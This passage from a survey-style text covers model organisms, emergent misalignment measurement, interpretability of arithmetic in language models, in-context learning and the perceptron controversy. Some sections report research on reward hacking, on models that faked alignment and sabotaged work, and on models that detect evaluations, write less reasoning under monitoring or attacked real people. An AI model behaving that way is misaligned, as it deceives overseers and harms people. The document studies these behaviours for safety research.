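A rise from 20% to 60% gives a score of 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the possible 80 percentage points. Averaged over all behaviours and training sets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

Even these extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning changed the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. It may have resisted emergent misalignment, or the training may have had less effect on it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they do not know how much the scores would vary between runs.

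They then asked the same models Betley's original eight questions. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, although their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A single rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed, but it is a poor way to tell which behaviours changed.

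Superficial features of the training data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Only 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again, as if it had become immune. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and risky advice could make the repaired model misaligned again.

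### Traces of narrow training

The main objection to model organisms is that narrow fine-tuning may change a model in ways that ordinary training does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 model organisms. Some had emergent misalignment, and 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees.

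The researchers gave each organism and its original version 10,000 random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the internal values h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here i is the text, j is the token's position and N is the number of texts. This average difference revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, though it should have contained little about that topic if fine-tuning had affected the model only when the topic came up. When the researchers added the difference back to the internal values of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

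They also gave such results to an AI agent that had to work out what each organism had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without these results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. By contrast, the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind.

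Minder and colleagues think the models overfit to a theme that all their training examples share. If every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely in any context. To test this, they cancelled the difference inside three of the models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the explanation implies.

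A detection method that works on model organisms may therefore be detecting strong traces of the narrow training rather than the unwanted behaviour. It could then fail on a deployed model that acquired the same behaviour from varied data. Failure on model organisms is more informative than success, because a method that misses the behaviour when these traces are present will probably do no better without them.

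### Mixing in other data

To weaken these traces, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could on average identify no more than the broad topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

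Mixing harmless examples into the training data can also make a behaviour harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations. Less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when it was told to format its answers as Python code. In another experiment, the training data were 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish. None of the resulting model's answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were.

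Mixing other data into the fine-tuning set can make the chosen behaviour seem to disappear when it has only become conditional on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning examples. Researchers who do this therefore have to test the model organism with such prompts as well as ordinary ones. A model organism trained on mixed data may also be a more realistic test, since developers usually train on far more good examples than bad ones.

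### Misbehaviour from reinforcement learning

Model organisms would be more convincing if similar behaviour arose without anyone writing examples of it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this in 2025 by training models on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real products. They used **reinforcement learning**, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The models learned **reward hacking**, earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tricking the test that checks a program.

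According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models in the earlier study became broadly misaligned. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. This resembles emergent misalignment from insecure code, although the training rewarded only the hacks. The researchers had also trained the models on artificial documents about reward hacking. As its title indicates, the later study used reinforcement learning alone and got reward hacking without egregious misalignment. The documents may therefore have been necessary for the broad misalignment, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

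MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies: preventing the hacks, giving the model varied safety training, and **inoculation prompting**. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour or describe it as acceptable. Training is then less likely to change how the model behaves when prompts don't ask for the bad behaviour. Smaller experiments had shown the same benefit, so inoculation prompting seems to work in both kinds of training.

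Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave some misalignment behind. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated that instruction in later tests, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The training answers came from another model, whereas reinforcement learning uses a model's own, so they repeated the training with answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself. The rate fell to 11.6%, and changes in wording that had triggered misalignment after the first training no longer did.

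### Models that notice the test

Capable models may detect that a situation is artificial and behave differently because of it, a difficulty that does not arise with Ising's magnets or Schelling's agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, discusses how such changes affect oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

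A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for such an influence in Mythos 5.2's internal values during its own tests. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the test conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents write much less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

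The direction matters because suspicion can make behaviour worse as well as better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

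Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, because the model may behave differently once it believes the situation is real. If researchers fine-tune such a model to misbehave and it then behaves well, they must work out whether the training failed or the model recognised the test.

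## Checking whether a result holds in larger models

A model organism is already a language model, so a result found in one may not have far to go. Networks that learn only addition are much further from the systems people use, since they have one or two layers and see nothing but sums. A researcher who wants to know whether a result from such a network holds in a large language model can proceed in four steps:

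1. Say what should be the same in the larger model, and what finding would count against it.
2. Move from the small model towards the large one by changing one feature at a time.
3. Repeat the measurements over several training runs and sizes, which is robustness analysis with trained networks in place of equations.
4. Intervene on the proposed mechanism in the larger model, because a model can contain a pattern without using it.

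### Interpolation

Liu calls the second step interpolation. If a researcher fully understands a toy model and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere on the path between them. Finding where it changes helps explain the difference.

In one of Liu's examples, a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, showed an intriguing effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a simple network and points in a plane. But it was unclear whether the effect had the same cause in both models, and the student's measure for the toy model did not carry over to the real one.

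The toy model differed from the original in both its network and its data, so either could have caused the different results. Liu suggested an intermediate model that keeps the full-size network but trains it on only ten pictures, one from each class. If the measure works there, the complexity of the photographs causes it to fail in the original. If it fails there too, the network is the likelier cause.

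Researchers can also start with a complex case and simplify it. In another example, a model behaved strangely on real data but not on a student's artificial dataset, even when the artificial data were made more complicated. The real data, however, had an adjustable parameter that could make them simpler.

### Five senses of "the same mechanism"

A transformer layer contains several **attention heads**, each of which decides separately how much every earlier token counts. Their order within a layer is arbitrary, so the first head in layer 3 of one model need not correspond to the first head in layer 3 of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore distinguishes five ways in which two models can share a mechanism:

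| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job, wherever it is |
| Positional | The component is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Relational | The component works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | The component's weights or internal values have the same geometric arrangement |

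Trott considers only the functional correspondence strictly necessary, but the other kinds are further evidence that two components are alike. Induction heads are an example. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so if a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", it predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Researchers have found these heads in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar points in training. They always work together with a head that attends to the previous token.

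Trott studied timing and position in these previous-token heads. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training and repeated the training from different random starting weights. Trott used nine runs each of the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott scored each head by the share of attention that a token gives to the one before it, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first, so a head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

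In all four model sizes, the highest score began to rise sharply around training step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level.

The heads' position varied much more than their timing. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers. Someone who finds such a head in one Pythia run can predict roughly when a similar head will appear in another, but not exactly in which layer.

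All 36 models learned from the same text, so the common timing may depend on the data or the training schedule. Trott deliberately chose this narrow group as the case in which a mechanism should generalise most easily. The study also measured only where the heads attend and included no intervention, so it does not show what the models use the heads for.

### Addition in pretrained language models

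The small transformers that learned modular addition represented numbers as positions on several circles. Language models have to add ordinary numbers, which do not wrap around, and they learn this alongside everything else in their training text.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for circles in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. At each layer, they used the model's internal values to calculate a score for each possible answer. These scores were largely made up of a few waves, known as Fourier features. Long waves raised the scores of all the numbers near the right answer. Other waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the score of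 every even number, because 108 is even.

The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones, with periods of about 10 or less. They did this separately for the attention layers and for the feed-forward layers, the ordinary units that follow attention:

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
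| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the proposed roles. Without the long waves in the feed-forward layers, the answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, they were wrong by less than 6.

When the same network was trained only on the sums, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy. It had no short waves and was often wrong by one. The earlier training on text had therefore changed the mechanism as well as the accuracy. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from random weights, but it reached 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained **embeddings**, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its input tokens. These embeddings already contained waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

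### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. The researchers described the representation of a number a with nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

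The first quantity forms a straight line and the others form four circles. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

They tested it with **activation patching**, which means inserting internal values from one run of a model into another. The model reads a sum with the wrong first number, and the researchers replace its representation of that number with the one for the right number. They then measure how much the score of the right answer rises. The table compares the model's actual values with two approximations, each made from nine quantities. One is the helix, and the other is a standard statistical summary (principal components) that makes no assumption about circles:

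| Problem given to GPT-J | Actual values | Helix | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the actual values. For the last three problems, it does worse than the statistical summary, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

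In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn this into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, mainly because the helix for the sum appears at the last position. But the pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, so the helix shows what the model has computed, not which of the two methods it used. Zhong and colleagues told the two apart in small networks by checking whether the scores weakened for numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle.

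The studies of GPT-2-XL and GPT-J also found differences in which parts of the model perform addition. In GPT-2-XL, the short waves mattered mostly in attention, whereas in GPT-J the feed-forward layers build the whole helix for the sum. The models differ in design, size and fine-tuning, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

The helix does explain a pattern in the errors. If the four circles have equal weight and the right answer is 62, then 62 scores 4, 52 and 72 score 3.81, and 61 and 63 score 1.12. 52 and 72 score almost as high as 62 because only the largest circle distinguishes them from it. The errors of a model that adds this way should mostly be multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues found this for 93% of GPT-J's errors, 73% of those of the smaller model Phi-2 and all of GPT-4's. However, a model that adds digit by digit and fails to carry would also be off by 10, so the errors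 alone do not favour the helix.

### Heuristics and digits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. On this account, many units each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. For example, the paper classifies one unit as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6, and this unit raises the score of "5" the most.

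Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that separate groups of units work out the hundreds, tens and units. They looked for units whose values depend on the digits in one position, and then swapped the values of those units between two sums. In one case the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578. When it received the values of the units-digit group from 261 + 512 = 773, it answered 573. The table shows how often such a swap changed only the intended digit of a sum:

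| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The effect appears in all three models, even though each represents a three-digit number as one token. But it is only about half as strong in the 70-billion-parameter Llama as in the smaller one. The larger model may have back-up mechanisms, like the redundant frequencies that Schiffman found in small networks, or the method may have missed more of the relevant units. The main experiments also left out sums with carries, which are the hardest to explain if digits are processed independently. Baeumel and colleagues report the same mechanisms for these sums in a supplementary test on Llama 3 8B.

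These accounts overlap, since a heuristic that favours even answers is a wave with period 2, and the last digit of a number is its position on a circle of ten. Baeumel and colleagues also describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. This resembles the division between long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form one coherent algorithm or a collection of separate habits.

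### Similar representations with different functions

Two studies from 2026 show why finding the same waves in many models is not enough to conclude that they all use the same mechanism.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. The waves even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The researchers then trained networks with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and tested whether a simple linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect classification. All five networks had the waves:

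| Network and training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, original text | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design), original text | 77.8 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design), original text | About 0 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Transformer, numbers replaced at random according to their overall frequency | About 0 |

An example adapted from Fu and colleagues' proof shows how a wave can be present but useless to such a classifier. Write a number as n = r + 10m, so that r is its last digit, and represent it by a single value:

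$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

Suppose A is 1. If B is 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at 7, 7.001 and 7.002, well away from 8. If B is 1, 17 lies at 8, the same position as the number 8. The average positions of numbers with consecutive last digits still differ by 1, so the wave with period 10 is just as strong, but a number's position no longer determines its last digit.

Earlier conclusions that rest only on such waves are therefore unreliable. The removal experiments in GPT-2-XL do not have this problem, because they showed that the model's answers depended on the waves.

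The experiments also show a limit of changing one feature at a time, since a change that improves one design can make another worse. Replacing AdamW, a common training method, with a newer one called Muon raised the transformer's last-digit score from 72.1 to 85.4. In another recurrent design, Mamba-2, the same change lowered the score from 80.1 to 76.7.

Interventions can also give different results in models with similar waves. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 4 12B for a small set of internal directions that control its answers to arithmetic problems. Swapping the values along 22 directions between two problems usually swapped the answers. The 11 directions most closely aligned with waves produced 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

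The way the models write numbers may contribute to this difference. Llama 3.1 writes any number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma 4 writes one digit at a time and has to store the remaining digits until it writes them. Juan and colleagues found 13 directions that barely affect the digit Gemma is writing. When two answers shared their first digit, swapping the values along these directions changed the second digit to that of the other answer in 77.6% of cases.

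Even one model can represent the same number differently when it reads a problem from an image instead of text. In Gemma, the directions found for one format gave, on average, only 53.2% of the effect in the other. Fitting a rotation and a change of scale between the two raised this to 91.4%. Standard similarity measures ignore rotations, so they would not have shown the difference.

### What survives of the small-network account

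Of the findings from small networks, the circular representation has transferred best to larger models. Circles also help to determine the sum in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, but they explain much less in Gemma 4. It is less certain how large models combine the circles, because the evidence does not clearly distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm or from a set of heuristics. No account of a large model is as complete as the one Nanda and colleagues gave for their one-layer transformer.

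Other details differ in larger models. The frequencies in small networks are more or less random, while language models tend to use periods that suit decimal numbers. Fu and colleagues showed that the periods depend on how the numbers are written by training networks on sums in base 15, which developed periods of 3, 5 and 15. In their training on ordinary text, both the waves and the last-digit scores grew gradually, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

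The choice of modular arithmetic as a toy task looks better than one might expect. When a model splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, it has to calculate each token of the answer as

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000$$

With nine-digit sums, Fu and colleagues found the same waves under both training methods, and the last digit was almost perfectly readable. With three-digit sums, where every number is a single token, the result depended on the training method and the random starting weights. Under AdamW, one run generalised to new sums and the other never did. So the wrap-around that seemed artificial in the toy task also appears in how language models split up long numbers.

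### Learning from examples in the prompt

The second case is **in-context learning**, a more general ability. If a prompt contains "sea, mer; dog, chien; house,", a language model can continue with "maison", although its parameters don't change. A well-known explanation is that, as the model reads the prompt, it does something like gradient descent, the method of small corrections used in training.

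Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how one attention layer could do this. Each prompt gives N examples of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ that follow a linear rule, and then a new input x. Ordinary gradient descent would start with a linear model whose weights are all zero. After one step of size η, that model predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

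An attention layer can calculate exactly this sum. It multiplies the new input by each example input, then adds up the example outputs, weighted by the results. The researchers had to leave out the softmax, which normally turns these results into positive weights that add up to 1. They call the simplified version linear attention.

Suppose the rule is y = 2x and the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2). The products of input and output add up to 12. With a step size of 0.5, the learned weight is 0.5 × 12 ÷ 3 = 2, which correctly predicts 6 for x = 3. If the example inputs are doubled and the rule stays the same, the products add up to 48 and the learned weight is 8, four times too high. A fixed step size therefore works only for inputs of roughly the expected size.

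Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on many prompts, each with ten examples of a new rule. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. When the inputs or outputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent lost accuracy together, which would be unlikely if the two methods were unrelated. Once rescaled, the trained weights matched the ones the researchers had written by hand.

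Other theorists strengthened the result within this setting. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one step of gradient descent gives the lowest loss that one layer of linear attention can reach on such data. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks learn the same algorithm, so the algorithm is not specific to transformers.

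But one step from zero is a very limited form of gradient descent. The linear model starts by predicting 0 for every example, so its first errors are the outputs themselves. The formula is then a sum of the outputs weighted by similarity, and only further steps correct earlier predictions. Networks with several attention layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues matched them only with a modified method that also transforms the inputs between steps.

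They suggested that language models learn from prompts by similar mechanisms, although they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

### The test on LLaMA-7B

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. Both this test and the original proposal are now part of the subject's history, but the test is a good example of how to check whether a result holds in larger models.

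Shen and colleagues distinguished the claim that a transformer can have weights that make it perform gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The small networks support the first claim but not the second, because they were trained only on prompts full of regression examples.

Reordering the examples is a simple way to test whether a model uses the formula. The sum in the formula is the same in any order, so the predictions of a model that uses it should not change. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its predictions varied considerably. They varied more than those of models fine-tuned on the same examples, even with training methods that process examples one at a time and are therefore somewhat sensitive to order.

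The researchers also compared the two kinds of learning directly. They listed the model's ten most likely tokens after fine-tuning it on a few examples, and again after giving it the same examples in a prompt. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more examples, with accuracy on the news items rising from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512.

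A further objection was that the hand-written weights are mostly zeros, over 99.99% in some tables of weights, while LLaMA's are not. This is less persuasive, because Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the tables affect the output, so many other sets of weights would do the same calculation.

Together the results rule out an exact equivalence between fine-tuning LLaMA-7B and showing it examples, but some part of the model might still perform an approximate gradient step on its internal values. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or one table of weights in a middle or late layer, and could not feasibly test every possible part.

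Evidence in favour of the equivalence had a different weakness. Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal values in much the same direction as fine-tuning does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which cannot learn from a prompt. On a corrected version of one measure, where 1 means the same direction, the trained and untrained models both averaged 0.09 over five tasks, so the similarity could not be a sign of learning.

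Deutch and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning updates each layer using information from later layers, which is not available while a model processes a prompt. A version of gradient descent without this information matched in-context learning better, but the average similarity over six tasks was still low, rising from 0.10 to 0.17.

### Later work on small transformers

More recent studies have gone back to small transformers and made them more realistic in stages. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, first replaced the regression task with classification, which is closer to choosing the next token, and kept linear attention. One layer could still carry out a step of gradient descent. They then restored the softmax. For inputs of length 1, the layer's score for each class becomes

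$$\text{score} = c_1\,\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{in the class}} e^{\,c_2\,x_i\cdot x}}{\sum_{i} e^{\,c_2\,x_i\cdot x}}$$

Here c₁ and c₂ are numbers that the layer learns. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a step of gradient descent on transformed inputs, with a step size that shrinks when many examples are close to the new input. Examples similar to the new input count for much more than they do under linear attention. If c₂ is 5, an example whose product with the new input is 0.9 has 55 times the influence of one whose product is 0.1, instead of 9 times. Trained layers behaved much like these formulas, and softmax attention did better on harder versions of the task.

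The idea of gradient descent therefore still applies after two changes, but in a different form. The formula is also a weighted vote among the examples, so for a single layer, the gradient descent and weighted vote descriptions give the same predictions.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, obtained a less favourable result. They tested more than 30 small transformers, with standard softmax attention and up to 18 layers, on inferring a rule of the form y = ax + b from examples. The models were almost perfect on rules like those in training, but their predictions never went beyond certain limits, often close to the largest and smallest values seen in training. Training on a wider range of values widened these limits but made the predictions less precise.

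If all the outputs in a prompt are ten times as large, a gradient step from zero gives a prediction ten times as large, and so does an exact linear regression. With either method, the error should therefore stay the same as a share of the error from always answering 0. In Naim and colleagues' 12-layer model, that share rose from almost nothing to 37%. This is stronger evidence that the model isn't using gradient descent than a general loss of accuracy would be. The single linear layer in the original study had stayed close to gradient descent in a similar test.

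The mismatch thus already appears in transformers smaller than large language models. Naim and colleagues found limits in all their models, including a version without feed-forward layers that performed equally well on familiar rules, so those layers are not the cause. But their transformers also differed from the original layer in the softmax, the number of layers and the format of the examples. Changing these one at a time would show which introduces the limits.

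## When the simplification removes the difficulty

The neural tangent kernel makes training solvable by leaving out feature learning, and the gradient-descent account of in-context learning fits a single linear layer much better than it fits a language model. The mathematics was right in both cases, but people drew wider conclusions than it supported. The same thing happened in several of the best-known disputes in AI, and a careful reader could have noticed at the time which part of each conclusion had no support.

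### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the **perceptron**, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Its simplest form is a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A rule adjusts the weights after each error, and a theorem guarantees that this rule finds correct weights whenever they exist.

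For some tasks they do not exist. The **exclusive-or** of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weights would have to satisfy

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first inequality means θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no values of w₁, w₂ and θ satisfy all the inequalities, and training cannot find any.

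A hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. Let one hidden unit output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 and another if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and has a threshold of 0.5:

| Inputs | First hidden unit (at least one) | Second hidden unit (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
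| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. Their perceptron processes a black-and-white picture in two stages. It first applies a fixed set of simple tests to parts of the picture, and a threshold unit then weighs the results. They asked how much of the picture each test has to cover.

Tests that each look at only three points can detect whether a figure is convex, because any figure that isn't convex contains two points with a gap somewhere on the straight line between them. Whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, is much harder to compute. Minsky and Papert proved this with four figures, and a version of their proof needs only three long horizontal bars. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. The whole figure is connected if one end joins the middle bar to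 the top bar and the other end joins it to the bottom bar; otherwise, one bar is separate.

Suppose that each test sees only a small circle, much shorter than the bars. No test sees both ends, so switching the left end changes the total by a fixed amount a, and switching the right end changes it by a fixed amount b. If the total is T when both ends join the upper bars, a correct perceptron needs

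$$T \le \theta, \qquad T + a > \theta, \qquad T + b > \theta, \qquad T + a + b \le \theta$$

The first two inequalities imply that a is positive. Adding a to the third inequality then contradicts the fourth. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

Minsky and Papert extended the result to tests that look at a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. To detect connectedness on a 100-by-100 grid, a perceptron needs tests that each look at many hundreds of points. They warned that experimenters were ignoring limits that appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

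### What the theorems left open

These theorems are still true, but they apply to machines in which training adjusts a single layer of weights. Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about training machines with more layers. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes the few sentences they wrote on the subject. They saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these machines, and they asked researchers to examine "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They acknowledged that someone might still discover a powerful theorem about learning in such machines.

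The judgement was wrong, because in the 1980s researchers made training with hidden layers practical through **back-propagation**, a method that calculates how the loss depends on each weight in every layer. It uses units whose output changes gradually, because a threshold unit's output is flat except at one point, and a flat output doesn't show which way to change the weights. Developers train today's large language models with the same method.

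Readers in 1969 could have separated the theorems from the judgement. According to Olazaran, researchers already knew in 1961 that hidden units could solve some of the problems of single-layer networks. They lacked a method for finding the hidden weights, and a theorem about one layer has no bearing on whether such a method exists. The pessimism had some basis, since people had looked for a method for years without success, but many readers mistook that failed search for a proven limit of neural networks.

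David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, argued much of this in a 1970 review. He complained that Minsky and Papert treated as the final structure what perceptron researchers saw as "a temporary handhold". He also pointed out that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception is not defective if it fails at this. But Block had no training method to offer either.

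Historians disagree about how much damage the book did. In the familiar story, it ended research on neural networks for more than a decade, and Minsky said in 1981 that it had stopped papers on perceptrons. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) calls this reading of the proofs an official history. Olazaran attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols, whose supporters needed to justify its position and share of the funding.

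The timing partly supports him. Olazaran's earlier thesis describes a crisis that was already serious by 1965 or 1966. One leading group had turned to signal processing, and another ran out of money for its neural network project in 1966. Rosenblatt was unable to get large grants long before the book appeared, and he died in 1971. However, many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they may have contributed to the decline before it was published.

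Papert later protested that more than half of the book reported favourable findings about perceptrons. His essay *One AI or Many?* retells the affair as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are huntsmen sent to kill Snow White so that her jealous sister can keep the Defense Department's research money.

### The world of blocks

Symbolic AI had its own simplification. Its followers long mocked and ostracised researchers who used neural networks, according to the history *Neurons Spike Back*, and around 1970 they could cite an impressive program. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, conversed in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and could move these objects with a simulated arm.

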